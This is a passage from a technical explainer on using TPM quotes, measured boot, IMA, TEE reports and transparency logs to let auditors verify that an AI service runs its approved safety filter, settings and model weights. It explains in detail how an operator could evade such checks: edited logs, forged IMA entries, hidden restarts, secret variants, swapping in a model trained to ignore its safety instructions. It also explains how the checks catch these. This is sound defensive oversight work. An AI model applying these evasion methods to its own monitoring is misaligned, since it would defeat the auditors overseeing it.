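A program also has to read the digest from the container software and put it in the evidence, because the digest doesn't enter a TPM register automatically. That program and the container software are ordinary software on the server, so the digest is weak evidence unless the auditor also has measurements of them.

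### MITRE's controls for filters and weights

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to AI. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, wrote the draft with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary, and published version 0.9.6 for public comment in May 2026. The framework sorts evidence by whether it concerns the platform, the software image or the running system. Most of the evidence about the filter concerns the image.

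Control AI-L2.4 covers system prompts, filter rules and safety policies, which the draft calls guardrail configuration. IMA should hash these files when the software loads them, and the verifier should compare the hashes with approved values. If the filter runs under an ordinary account, IMA needs a custom rule, because `tcb` would skip the files.

The draft also recommends keeping such rules in dedicated files. If the developers write the threshold into the program instead, the container digest covers it, but every repair to the program changes the digest too. The auditor would see a new digest after each release and couldn't tell from it whether the threshold had changed. A separate settings file has its own hash, which should change only when someone changes the settings.

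Weights need different treatment because of their size. Spina and colleagues note that weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes and would take unacceptably long to hash at boot. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a 100-gigabyte file would take 100 seconds at every start. Spina and colleagues instead propose *authenticated encryption*, which adds a short tag to the encrypted data. Decryption with the right key fails if anyone has altered the data, so the server checks the weights as it decrypts them. A key service releases the key only after the server passes attestation, and the server should record the resulting digest as evidence.

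Spina and colleagues consider this equivalent to hashing for integrity. That seems right for detecting an intruder who tampers with stored files, but it is less clear for an audit, because anyone with the key can encrypt a different model and produce a valid tag. If the operator controls the key, successful decryption shows only that the operator encrypted the weights. To identify the model, the auditor needs the recorded digest or a signature from the model's publisher. Another control, AI-L2.2, requires such a signature over a list of the weights and their accompanying files. The digest also needs care, because the draft describes it as a digest of the encrypted files, and encrypting the same weights again would normally give a different one.

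For large files, an IMA rule can instead require a digest from fs-verity, which builds a tree of hashes over one file much as dm-verity does over a disk. The kernel can record this digest when a program opens the file and check the file's blocks as the program reads them. If the file has no fs-verity digest, IMA logs the all-zero entry.

The draft warns that IMA may miss interpreted and dynamic code, which fits the trouble with scripts. IMA works best for compiled programs and for files that the operator installs in advance, but AI systems often use languages such as Python and Node.js, and may load code while running, compile it on the spot or fetch it from elsewhere. For such systems, Spina and colleagues recommend also monitoring what the processes do, such as which network connections they open.

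### Confidential virtual machines, enclaves and GPUs

An operator may run the filter inside a confidential virtual machine, which the processor shields from its host. The processor platform then measures what the host loads into the virtual machine's memory before the virtual machine starts. This is usually the virtual firmware and not the filter, so the same gap appears. Some platforms make the gap easier for the operator to close than others.

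| Platform | What the start-up measurement covers | Is something loaded later covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Initial memory, usually the virtual firmware | Only if software in the machine extends a runtime register |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Initial memory, sometimes with hashes of the kernel and its options | Not directly |
| AMD SEV-SNP with a virtual TPM | The same | Yes, if IMA or other software records it in a PCR |
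| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The whole enclave image | Only if software in the enclave extends a further register |
| NVIDIA GPU | The GPU's firmware, driver version and protection mode | No |

Intel TDX has a launch measurement (MRTD) and four runtime measurement registers (RTMR0 to RTMR3). The launch measurement is fixed once the virtual machine starts, but software inside the machine can extend the runtime registers, which work like PCRs and use SHA-384. By convention, RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration, RTMR1 the boot loader and kernel, and RTMR2 the kernel's options and start-up files, while RTMR3 is free for other uses. A program could hash the settings file and extend RTMR3 with the result. According to its documentation, IMA keeps its running value in a TPM register, so on a machine with no virtual TPM the operator has to arrange for something else to hash the file and extend RTMR3.

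AMD SEV-SNP has a single launch digest and no runtime registers. Nothing loaded after launch can change the digest, but the operator can make it cover more by including hashes of the kernel, its start-up files and its options in the initial memory. The virtual firmware checks all three against these hashes before it starts the kernel. If the options contain the root hash of a dm-verity disk, the digest also depends on any settings file on that disk, so changing a setting from 0.80 to 0.99 changes the digest.

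Otherwise, operators often add a virtual TPM, which is software that behaves like the chip. It has its own PCRs, so measured boot and IMA work as they do on a physical server, with the same gaps. If the virtual TPM runs inside the protected machine at a higher privilege level than the machine's kernel, the launch digest can cover it. If it runs on the host, whoever controls the host could make it report any values.

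AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that Amazon's cloud customers create from a prepared image. Their PCR numbers have different meanings from those on a PC. PCR 0 holds the hash of the whole image, PCR 1 that of the kernel and start-up files, and PCR 2 that of the application. PCR 3 identifies the access role assigned to the parent server, PCR 4 identifies that server, and PCR 8 holds the hash of the image's signing certificate. A settings file inside the image therefore changes PCR 0. An enclave has no lasting storage and no direct network connection, so later settings arrive through the parent server. These settings don't change the start-up registers, so the enclave's software has to record them in a spare register.

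A GPU produces its own report, signed with a key independent of the processor's. According to Spina and colleagues, this report records the GPU's model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether its protected mode is on. They require the report's nonce to come from the same inputs as the processor's, so that an operator can't pair a good report from one machine with a GPU in another. A server with eight GPUs must produce eight reports, and the whole server fails attestation if any of them fails.

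The GPU's attestation report does not identify the model's weights. Two servers could both return valid GPU reports while running different models, or while one runs the original model and the other runs a version trained to ignore its safety instructions. Evidence about the weights has to come from the CPU side, where software can record their digest before sending them to the GPU.

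## How a signed quote is produced and checked

After the server records the filter and its settings in a register, the auditor needs the register's value in a form the operator cannot alter. The TPM provides this by signing a quote. To rely on the signature, the auditor also needs evidence that the signing key is in a genuine TPM and that this TPM is in the server under audit.

### The endorsement key and the attestation key

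A TPM uses two kinds of key for this. The *endorsement key* identifies the chip. The TPM derives it from a secret seed that never leaves the chip, and the manufacturer normally issues a certificate for the key's public half. An *attestation key* signs quotes. The TPM creates one when software on the server requests it, and one TPM can have many.

The endorsement key and the attestation key are separate mainly for privacy. The concern in the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) is that an endorsement key is unique to its chip. If a laptop used it with every service, the services could pool their records to track the owner. With several attestation keys, the owner can show each service a different one. An attestation certificate authority checks the endorsement key and then certifies that the attestation key is in a genuine TPM, without identifying which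 one. With *direct anonymous attestation*, a signature proves that it came from a genuine TPM, but even the authority that certified the chip cannot trace it. Auditors have little use for this anonymity because they need to establish which server answered.

There is also a practical reason to have two keys. Parsec's *Key Attestation Parameters*, from an open-source project that gives programs a common interface to security hardware, notes that the endorsement keys manufacturers certify are overwhelmingly decryption keys. A decryption key cannot sign a quote or a certificate for the attestation key, so the auditor has to link the two keys by sending the TPM something to decrypt.

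### Credential activation

The exchange that links them is called *credential activation*. Debian's *credential-activation.md* describes it as a way to verify remotely that two keys are on the same TPM and that one of them has particular properties. If the auditor runs it directly, it goes like this:

1. The server sends the endorsement key's certificate and the public part of the attestation key, which includes a list of the key's properties.
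2. The auditor checks the certificate. The auditor also checks that the TPM generated the attestation key, that the key cannot leave the chip, and that it is *restricted*, meaning that it signs only hashes the TPM itself has computed. The auditor then computes the key's *name*, a hash that covers its public part.
3. The auditor chooses a random secret and encrypts it so that only the TPM with the endorsement key can recover it. The encrypted package includes an integrity code that depends on the attestation key's name.
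4. The TPM uses the endorsement key to recover a seed, from which it derives one key to check the package and another to decrypt the secret. It releases the secret only if the attestation key with that name is loaded in the same chip.
5. The server returns the secret, and the auditor records the attestation key as genuine.

An operator might create an attestation key in ordinary software and keep the private half. The TPM will not release the secret because that key is not loaded in it, and no other chip can decrypt the package. The exchange would succeed if the operator first imported the key into the TPM, but an imported key cannot have the property of never leaving the chip, and the auditor would notice this in step 2. The operator cannot misstate the key's properties either, because its name depends on them.

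According to *tpm2_makecredential(1)*, Arch Linux's manual for a tool that builds the encrypted package, the party building it needs only the attestation key's name, which protects privacy. But the name is a hash, so an auditor who receives only the name cannot read the key's properties from it.

Credential activation still does not identify the server. According to Keylime's documentation, an endorsement certificate contains no information about the machine around the chip, and Keylime does not by default verify which machine a key belongs to. An operator could therefore use a good server's TPM to answer challenges meant for a bad one. The auditor can prevent this with a *platform certificate*, in which an authority such as the machine's manufacturer vouches for the physical connection between the TPM and the machine. Some manufacturers also issue device identity certificates that include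 a serial number. Otherwise, the auditor needs an inventory of which key belongs to which server, preferably one compiled by the auditor on site rather than supplied by the operator.

### The fields of a quote

To request a quote, the auditor sends a nonce and a list of registers. Software on the server passes both to the TPM, which fills in a standard structure, hashes it and signs the hash with the attestation key. The structure comes from the 2019 edition of the specification. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists three later editions. The most recent is Version 185, from March 2026.

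| Field | What it holds | Deception it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | A fixed value that begins every statement the TPM makes about itself | Getting the attestation key to sign a quote that the operator wrote |
| Type | The kind of statement, here a quote | Presenting a signed statement about something else as a quote |
| Signer's name | A hash that identifies the attestation key and its place among the TPM's keys | Signing with a copy of the key somewhere else |
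| Caller's data | The verifier's nonce | Submitting an old quote again |
| Clock | Milliseconds of powered time since someone last cleared the TPM, with a flag for whether the value is safe | Presenting stored quotes in the wrong order |
| Reset count | Full resets since the TPM was last cleared | Hiding a restart between two quotes |
| Restart count | Suspensions and dynamic launches since the last full reset | Hiding one of these between two quotes |
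| Firmware version | The version of the TPM's own firmware | Changing that firmware unnoticed |
| Selected registers | Which PCRs the quote covers, and in which bank | Leaving out the register that would show a change |
| Combined digest | One hash over the values of those registers | Altering the values, or the log that explains them |

The opening marker and the restriction on the attestation key together prevent an operator from getting a forged quote signed with that key. The marker is the byte FF followed by the letters "TCG", as shown in Yubico's *Source code for fido2.attestation.tpm*. When software sends outside data to the TPM for hashing, the TPM checks whether the data begins with this marker. If it does, the TPM does not issue the ticket that the software needs to have the attestation key sign the hash.

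A quote does not list the register values separately. If the auditor asks for PCRs 4, 8, 9 and 10, the TPM computes

digest = H(PCR_4 || PCR_8 || PCR_9 || PCR_10)

and signs the result. The auditor has to check the list of selected registers as well as the digest. If the operator's software asked the TPM for PCRs 4, 8 and 9 only, the quote would be genuine and the nonce correct, but the quote would contain nothing from IMA about the filter.

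The TPM usually disguises the two counts and the firmware version because their exact values could help someone recognise a particular machine, which would defeat the purpose of separate attestation keys. The code in Android's *Attest spt* adds an offset to each of the three numbers before signing. The offset depends on the TPM and the signing key, so it stays the same across quotes signed with that key. A TPM on its 41st reset might report 2,918,004,117, then 2,918,004,118 after the next reset.

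The differences between the offset values remain useful, but the auditor cannot tell whether the TPM runs firmware with a known flaw. The TPM leaves out the offsets if the attestation key belongs to the *endorsement hierarchy*, the group of keys under the same seed as the endorsement key. Privacy matters much less for a server in a data centre than for someone's laptop, so an auditor could reasonably require such a key.

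The TPM's clock doesn't show the actual date or time. Software can move it forward or change its speed, though only a change of owner can set it back. To date a quote, the auditor should record when the nonce was sent and when the reply arrived.

### The verifier's algorithm

The auditor, or a verifier program working for the auditor, then checks the quote in this order:

1. **Certificates.** Follow the chain from the attestation key to an authority the auditor trusts, or find the key in the auditor's own record of credential activations. Check that no certificate in the chain has expired and that its issuer has not revoked it, for instance because someone extracted a key from the chip. Confirm that the key belongs to the server in question.
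2. **Signature.** Verify the signature with the attestation key's public half. Check the opening marker and the type.
3. **Nonce.** Compare the nonce in the quote with the one sent. Compare the clock and the counts with those in the previous quote.
4. **Replay.** Check that the quote covers the registers requested. Replay the event logs to compute each register's value, hash the values together, and compare the result with the combined digest.
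5. **Appraisal.** Compare the individual events with the measurements the auditor has decided to accept.

Appraisal has to come last because the event log is an unverified file from the operator until the replay matches, and anyone can write a log full of approved hashes.

In step 5, the verifier should check the start-up events before the IMA entries, because a modified kernel could write an approved hash for the filter into the IMA log. According to Keylime's documentation, the IMA log can be trusted only if the start-up log can.

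### The example server with two different filters

The toy formula from the start-up example, extend(p, m) = (7p + 3m) mod 101, can also illustrate how a quote is replayed. As before, the approved firmware, loader and kernel leave the start-up register at 72. Suppose IMA's register starts at 0 and receives three entries: 50 for the `boot_aggregate` entry, 23 for the approved filter and 61 for the approved settings file. The register goes to 49, then 8, then 37. Combining the two registers with the same formula gives 7 × 72 + 3 × 37 = 615, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 101. The TPM signs a quote with 9 as its digest.

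The auditor finds the certificates, signature and nonce in order. Replaying the log gives 72 and 37, which combine to 9, the value in the quote. All the events are on the approved list, so the server passes.

Now suppose the server loads an unapproved filter that measures as 77. IMA's register goes to 49, then 69, then 60, and the combined digest is 78. The certificates, signature and nonce still pass their checks. If the operator sends the true log, replaying it gives 78, so the quote passes step 4. It fails step 5 because 77 is not an approved measurement.

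The operator might replace 77 with 23 in the log to avoid this. The events would then all look approved, but the quote would fail one step earlier, because replaying the edited log gives 9 and the TPM signed 78.

| Case | IMA entries in the log | Digest from replay | Digest in quote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved filter | 50, 23, 61 | 9 | 9 | Passes |
| Unapproved filter, true log | 50, 77, 61 | 78 | 78 | Fails at step 5 |
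| Unapproved filter, edited log | 50, 23, 61 | 9 | 78 | Fails at step 4 |

### Verification and appraisal

The first four steps, called *verification*, establish that this TPM reported these register values after the auditor chose the nonce, and that the log accounts for the values. The server with the unapproved filter and the true log passes all four. The Trusted Computing Group designed the system to let a machine enter any state, including an insecure one, but to require an accurate report of that state. In the fifth step, *appraisal*, the auditor decides whether the state is acceptable, and two auditors with different approved lists could reach opposite results from the same quote.

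A failed verification and a failed appraisal also call for different responses. If the signature check or the replay fails, the auditor learns very little about the filter. The operator may have edited the log, but a replay can also fail without tampering, and a second attempt might succeed. A failed appraisal at step 5 is much more informative because it gives the auditor signed evidence of a particular unapproved measurement. If a tool reports both as "attestation failed", the auditor can't tell from the report which one occurred.

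An approved measurement does not by itself prove that the approved file was loaded. Keylime's documentation warns that an attacker could add entries to the IMA log that are indistinguishable from real ones, because a TPM accepts measurements from any program. An operator with administrator access could therefore send the approved filter's hash without loading the filter. Keylime's developers consider this harmless in ordinary use, where the aim is to find unauthorised files and an extra entry cannot remove a bad one. But a false entry could mislead an auditor who is checking that the filter was loaded. IMA may still record the program that sent the false entry when that program starts, so the auditor should be wary of an approved list that includes general tools for extending registers.

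### A restart between two quotes

Suppose the auditor takes a quote at nine on Monday morning, and the server passes. At ten, the operator restarts it with the unapproved filter. At eight on Tuesday morning, the operator restarts it with the approved one, and at nine the auditor takes a second quote. This quote has a new nonce and a valid signature, and its combined digest can be identical to the first, because the registers reset at each restart and then received the same measurements as they had before the first quote.

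If the reset count is 2,918,004,117 in Monday's quote and 2,918,004,119 in Tuesday's, the server restarted twice between them. The offset doesn't affect the difference between the counts. The auditor still doesn't know what the server ran in between. The restarts might have been for two routine kernel updates, but the auditor would need the operator's maintenance records, or quotes from the intervening hours, to find out.

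The restart count covers events that do not reset the whole machine. Arch Linux's manual page for the tool that reads these values, *tpm2_readclock(1)*, defines the count as the number of TPM shutdown commands and dynamic launches since the last full reset. A dynamic launch clears PCRs 17 to 22 without changing the reset count, so an auditor who relies on those registers should compare both counts.

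An operator could try to hide restarts by clearing the TPM, which resets the counts to zero. Clearing also replaces the seed for the owner's keys, so an attestation key under that seed stops working and the operator has to register a new one. Clearing does not change the seed for the endorsement hierarchy, so the operator can create the same key there again. The TPM does not disguise the counts with an offset when it signs with such a key, and the auditor should ask for an explanation if the reset count or the clock has gone down.

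### Reports from a trusted execution environment

A TEE can produce evidence without a TPM. Software inside the protected region asks for a report, and the processor platform fills in the measurement of what it loaded there. A processor key signs the report, and a certificate chain connects that key to the processor's manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* lists three checks for the verifier: the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement against a trusted reference, and the freshness of the nonce.

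The list is shorter because the report gives the launch measurement directly, so the verifier has no log to replay for it. If software has extended the runtime registers of an Intel TDX machine, the verifier still has to replay a log of those measurements, as it does for a TPM. The second check is also an appraisal because it tests whether the verifier accepts the measurement, and a report can be genuine even if its measurement is unfamiliar.

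The nonce in a TEE report goes in a field that the caller can fill with any data. A TPM quote has a similar field, and the hardware signs the contents of both without interpreting them. On a server with a TPM, any program with permission to use the attestation key can request a quote and supply the data, whereas a request for a TEE report comes from inside the protected region, so the report connects the data to the software there.

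A filter running in a TEE can use this to prove that a key is its own. It generates a key pair, keeps the private half in protected memory, and puts the following value in the free field:

data = H(nonce || public key)

The auditor receives the public key along with the report, hashes the key and compares the result with the hash in the report. If they match, the auditor can use the key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. Without the hash in the report, the host could pass on a genuine report with its own public key, then read or change everything the auditor sent. In a confidential virtual machine, the report ties the key only to the machine as a whole, because other programs in it may also be able to request reports.

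The free field can also connect a virtual TPM to the confidential virtual machine it serves. A physical TPM exists only once, but Keylime's documentation warns that a malicious host could clone a virtual machine together with its virtual TPM, then mix messages from the two copies so that the verifier attributes one machine's quotes to the other. One remedy is for each virtual TPM to create a new attestation key when its machine starts, and for the machine to put a hash of that key in the free field of its TEE report. The auditor first checks the report to learn which attestation key belongs to that machine, then checks the machine's quotes in the usual five steps.

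## Deciding which measurements to accept

The example server passed because 23 and 61, the measurements of its filter and settings file, were on the auditor's approved list. A measurement that a verifier expects in this way is a *reference value*. A hash like 4a9f… doesn't identify the file it came from, so someone has to tell the auditor that it belongs to the settings file with the threshold at 0.80, and the auditor needs a reason to believe them.

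### Three sources of reference values

The quickest way to get reference values is to capture them from a machine believed to be in good order. Someone starts the machine, reads its registers and event logs, and saves the results as the standard for later checks. Trzupek, in *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a presentation for the certificate company DigiCert, proposes this for hospital devices such as MRI scanners. Many have been in use for years in a fixed configuration that the regulator cleared, and the hospital cannot take them offline. An engineer would record the values once and compare later quotes with them.

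Recording reference values from the operator's own server is circular. If that server has the threshold at 0.99 when the operator records its values, the hash of the 0.99 file becomes the standard, and every other server with the same file passes. Comparing servers can still reveal one that missed an update or changed after the recording, but it can't show whether the threshold was 0.80, which is what the auditor wanted to know. To check that, the auditor can install a separate machine from files they have examined and record the reference values there.

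A supplier can instead sign a list of hashes for its releases. This works fairly well for firmware, because the server's manufacturer usually has no stake in whether the operator's filter is on. The auditor still has to trust the manufacturer's signing key, its build system and its account of what each release contains. Signed lists are weaker evidence for the filter, because its supplier is often the operator.

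The remaining option is recomputation, in which the auditor obtains the source files, produces the final files from them and computes the hashes. This takes a minute for the settings file, since the auditor can open it, see the value 0.80 and hash it, but a compiled program takes more work.

| Source of the value | What the auditor must trust | How a dishonest operator could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
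| Capture from the operator's server | The state of that server on the day | Set the threshold to 0.99 before the capture |
| Capture from a machine the auditor installed | The installation files and the auditor's procedure | Supply altered files and hope the auditor misses the change |
| List signed by the supplier | The supplier's key, build system and honesty | Sign the wrong hash, if the operator is the supplier |
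| Recomputation from source | The build tools and the auditor's reading of the source | Hide the change in source code that the auditor will read |

### Rebuilding the filter from source

Compiling the same source twice often gives two different files. The compiler may insert the date or the name of the folder it worked in, and a packaging tool may add files in whatever order the disk returns them. A *reproducible build* removes these differences, so that the same source, tools and settings always give the same bytes. For the filter, it would go like this:

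1. The operator gives the auditor the exact version of the source code, with a hash for every outside library it uses.
2. The operator lists the build tools, their versions and all the options.
3. The build instructions fix anything that would otherwise vary, such as dates, folder names and the order of files.
4. The auditor builds the filter on a separate machine and hashes the result.
5. The auditor compares that hash with the one in the server's event log.

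A match means that the server recorded the same bytes the auditor built. A mismatch doesn't show what differs, but if the operator hands over its own copy, the auditor can compare the two files. The difference might be a date that the instructions didn't hold constant, or an extra function. If the operator's file includes a digital signature, the auditor has to leave it out of the comparison or copy it into its own file, because only the operator can produce the signature.

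The auditor should get the compiler from a source other than the operator. A modified compiler could insert the same hidden code into both the operator's build and the auditor's, and the hashes would match.

Auditors can rarely reproduce a model's weights to check their hash. Repeating a large training run would cost far too much for an audit, and small differences in the order of calculations across many chips can change the resulting weights. The reference value therefore has to come from the model's publisher, or from someone who hashed the weights after examining or testing them.

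### Build provenance and lists of components

An auditor who cannot rebuild a program may be able to rely on *signed build provenance*. The service that builds the software signs a statement giving the hash of the output, the version of the source, and the tools and instructions it used. The auditor matches the hash in the statement to the one in the event log, then reads the version of the source named in the statement. The auditor is then trusting the build service instead of rebuilding the program. Google acknowledges that attestation in its own system is only as good as the infrastructure that builds the software. If the operator runs the build service and holds its signing key, the auditor is still relying on the operator's own statement.

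*Attestable Audits* applies a similar idea to models. Developers often *quantise* a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, which completely changes its hash. In the proposed system, software in a TEE receives the original model, produces the smaller version, hashes both and publishes a signed record that the smaller model came from the original. Someone who recognises the original can then trace the smaller model to it, though the two may answer some questions differently.

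A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the components inside a program, with their versions. In their MITRE draft, Spina and colleagues require a signed SBOM for each item of software. The verifier checks that every listed component is present at the stated version, and compares the list with the IMA log to find components that the supplier left out. Checking the list against a database of known vulnerabilities is optional. The SBOM doesn't replace a reference value, but when someone finds a flaw in a library, the auditor can use it to look up which approved releases contain that library.

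### How a transparency log exposes a secret variant

Suppose the operator signs two releases of the filter. The ordinary release goes to most customers. The other doesn't filter requests from one large client, and the operator sends its hash only to the verifier that checks that client's servers. Every verifier receives a valid signature and a matching measurement, and none can detect that the verifiers have different lists of accepted hashes.

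A *transparency log* is an append-only public record. Verifiers agree to reject any measurement that is not in the log, even if its signature is valid. An operator who wants to run a software variant must then either log it, where anyone can see the extra release and ask about it, or fail the check. The method comes from Certificate Transparency, which records website certificates. Google's *Transparent Logging* describes Trillian, a project that extends the method to any kind of data.

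Most such logs arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. In the tree that a draft from the IETF describes, the value of each parent is the hash of its two children combined. With four entries whose hashes are a, b, c and d, the top of the tree is

root = H( H(a || b) || H(c || d) )

The log's operator signs the root along with the number of entries. To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a || b), which form an *inclusion proof*. The verifier computes H(c || d), combines it with H(a || b), and compares the result with the signed root. For a log of a million entries, an inclusion proof needs only about 20 hashes. A *consistency proof* shows in a similar way that a newer tree contains all the entries of an older one in the same order.

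The log's operator could still keep two trees. It might show entries a, b, c and d to the public, and a, b, c and x to one verifier, where x is the secret variant. The inclusion proof for x would be correct, but its root would differ from the public one. The verifier can detect this by comparing its root with those that other people have received, because two different signed roots for a tree of four entries prove that the operator cheated. The operator also cannot later supply a consistency proof that joins the two trees. A verifier that never compares roots gets much less protection, so independent parties, often called witnesses, may collect and countersign roots.

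A log also needs people to read its entries, and its software can have flaws. Microsoft hired the security firm IOActive to test a log it intends to run in its Azure cloud. The findings in IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) include a command injection flaw and the disclosure of internal configuration through a public interface.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

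Apple uses a transparency log in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the service that handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple designed PCC to protect users' privacy, not to show that a safety filter is on. It is still a useful example for an auditor because Apple publishes the reference values and each user's device checks measurements against them.

In *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post introducing the system, Apple promises to log the measurements of all code that runs on its PCC servers. It also promises to publish the software image of every production build, including the operating system and applications, within 90 days of the build's log entry or when the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. An outsider might therefore have to wait up to three months after a new hash appears in the log to examine the software behind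 it.

Before sending a request, the user's device:

1. checks the server's certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware;
2. checks that the server's attested measurements match a release in the log;
3. encrypts the key for the request so that only servers that passed these checks can recover it.

If Apple installed an unlogged variant on one server, a device following these rules would not send requests to it. Apple also tries to prevent anyone from steering a chosen user to a compromised server. The routing information leaves out the user's identity, and a relay run by another company hides the device's IP address. These measures help while a release is in the log but nobody outside Apple has its image.

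Researchers can test Apple's server software as well as compare its hashes. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a Virtual Research Environment, which runs the software in a virtual machine on a Mac. With it, a researcher can check the log's consistency, download a release, start it, modify it and send requests to demonstration models. The virtual machine's kernel and start-up process differ slightly from those on a real server. Apple offers up to $100,000 for a way to execute code that the attestation doesn't cover, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks.

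Access to the software matters because attestation cannot show that a server deletes the data it has processed. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an independent analysis, notes that cryptography alone cannot force a server to delete a request, so the software must do so. Researchers can look for this behaviour in the published image, and users can review the log records on their own devices.

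Apple publishes source code for only some of PCC's security-critical components, under a limited-use licence. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, argues that nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source matches what the servers run without a reproducible build. Researchers can study the compiled programs instead, but that takes much longer. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), written by a security firm before Apple released any code, expected such analysis to be difficult or even impossible for Apple's custom AI hardware. In the terms used above, PCC offers a supplier's signed list in a public log, but outsiders cannot recompute most of the values on it.

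Settings need separate attention here too. In July 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded the contents list of Apple's PCC security guide. The list includes a chapter on properties that Apple can configure while a server is running and an appendix on the services that read them. An auditor of a similar system would need to know whether the filter's threshold can be changed in this way, because the release's hash might then not cover it.

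In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that devices will still trust only Apple-approved software and that Apple will publish all the binaries. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the system. It planned to phase in the protections during a summer preview. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) observes that the move requires users to trust additional vendors and firmware.

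Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, ranked cloud AI systems on four levels, from 0 to 3, at an industry conference. Level 1 includes measured boot and tamper-resistant logging, but transparency that outsiders can verify starts only at level 2. An operator could therefore reach level 1 with a list of approved hashes that nobody else can interpret.

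### Filters and models that stay secret

Many operators will not publish their filters, for fear of helping people get past them, and a company may also withhold its model's weights, which could be the most valuable thing it owns. When this material is withheld, the auditor needs another way to connect a hash to the data it was computed from.

An auditor can read the source code at the operator's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor also has to watch or perform the build and compute the hash, because the operator could otherwise show one program and supply the hash of another. Google arranged for NCC Group (2025) to review Private AI Compute, its counterpart to PCC. NCC Group reviewed the source code of the server that receives requests and examined how the system matches programs to its transparency log. Google describes its external validation as a first step and plans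 to allow deeper independent checks later. Until then, the public has to rely on the reviewer's competence and independence.

*Escrow* postpones the inspection. The operator deposits the source, build instructions and weights with a third party, which releases them to an investigator under agreed conditions, such as a serious incident. If the attested hash belongs to a filter that exempts one client, the investigator can discover it. But the third party should rebuild the program and hash the weights when it receives the deposit. Otherwise the operator could deposit the wrong files, and nobody would notice until an investigator needed them.

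The auditor can also approve a hash without publishing the code. The signed approval might state that a given hash belongs to version 3.2 of the filter, that the auditor read the source, and that the threshold in the accompanying settings file is 0.80. Other verifiers can then use the hash without seeing the source or the settings. Trzupek describes the equivalent for a medical device, where a regulator compares the hash of the running model with that of the version it cleared. Trzupek also notes that the industry still lacks a standard format for reference values for model weights, though it has such formats for firmware.

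*Attestable Audits* automates such an approval when the auditor and the model's developer don't trust each other. The developer supplies the model, and the auditor supplies the test program and questions. Each encrypts its files so that only an attested TEE can open them. The TEE runs the test and signs a record containing the result and the hashes of all three, which goes into a transparency log. When the developer later loads a model to serve users, another TEE hashes it and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. The model is secret, but the software that runs the test is public, with build steps that others can verify. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost about 22 times as much as running the model on a GPU. The paper estimates that suitable GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times.

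Publishing the hash of a small file can reveal its contents. If outsiders know the format of the settings file and the threshold is a number from 0.00 to 1.00 with two decimal places, there are only 101 possible files. Anyone can hash them all to find the match. An operator that wants to keep the threshold secret can add a long random string to the file and give that string only to the auditor.

### Updates and withdrawn versions

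Since every update changes a hash, the number of acceptable states multiplies quickly. Suppose an operator's servers use three versions of the firmware, four of the kernel, five of the filter and two of the settings file. These make 120 combinations, each with a different combined digest in the quote. IMA adds more digests, because programs may start in a different order each time. A verifier that replays the event log and checks each entry separately needs only 14 reference values for these files.

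The list still grows with each release, and old entries become dangerous. If version 3.1 of the filter has a flaw that lets anyone switch it off, an operator could reinstall it and pass while its hash is on the list. The same goes for an old settings file with a threshold of 0.90 that the auditor once accepted for a trial. But if entries are removed too early, servers that haven't yet updated will raise false alarms. A practical compromise is to accept both versions during the update and set a date on which the old one expires.

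A minimum version rule removes the need to withdraw each old hash individually. Spina and colleagues require one for a TEE's firmware and for a GPU's firmware and driver, so that a rollback to a vulnerable version fails. The hardware reports those version numbers directly. Nobody can tell from two hashes which file is newer, so to apply the rule to the filter, the auditor needs a trustworthy record of which version number belongs to each hash.

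An operator could also bring back an old list of reference values. Google stores each server's list in a signed policy on the server itself, so that checks don't depend on a central database. Someone who controlled the server might replace the policy with last year's, which would still have a valid signature and would accept last year's firmware. Google therefore gives each policy a unique revocation number and sends its verifiers a list of the numbers of withdrawn policies.

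Withdrawn entries should stay on record with their dates, because an auditor who examines a March quote in October has to know what was acceptable in March. If the auditor withdrew version 3.1 in June, a March quote with that version's hash isn't evidence of a breach, but a July quote with the same hash might be.

### MITRE's two-tier baseline

Someone also has to decide who may add entries to the list. Spina and colleagues are concerned about an insider at a *tenant*, a customer that rents computing from a platform. The insider has valid credentials, installs a modified kernel and adds its hash to the tenant's approved values. A verifier with a single list would accept the modified kernel.

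They propose a composite baseline with two tiers. The platform's vendor sets the values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software, and the tenant sets the values for its own applications. If the two conflict, the vendor's values take precedence. The verifier must have a technical way to tell the tiers apart, such as separate signing keys, so that a tenant cannot pass off its own entry as the vendor's. The software image fails the check if it differs from the composite baseline in any way.

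This protects the software that does the measuring, because a tenant cannot approve a kernel that sends false hashes to the TPM. It protects the output filter less, because the filter is an application and so belongs to the tenant's tier. If the operator under audit is the tenant, it can still approve the 0.99 file. If the operator owns the data centre and builds its own operating system, it may control both tiers.

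An auditor could extend the scheme by requiring someone outside the operator's company to hold a separate key for the filter and its settings. The operator could then update its other applications freely, but a new filter or threshold would fail verification until the keyholder approved its hash.

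## Which parts and parties must be trusted

A quote can pass all five of the auditor's checks while the server runs an unapproved filter, but only if something the checks depend on fails, such as the secrecy of a key or the honesty of a manufacturer. Security engineers use the term *trusted computing base* for everything that must work correctly for a claim to hold, and an auditor can test very little of it remotely.

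### Five assumptions behind a valid quote

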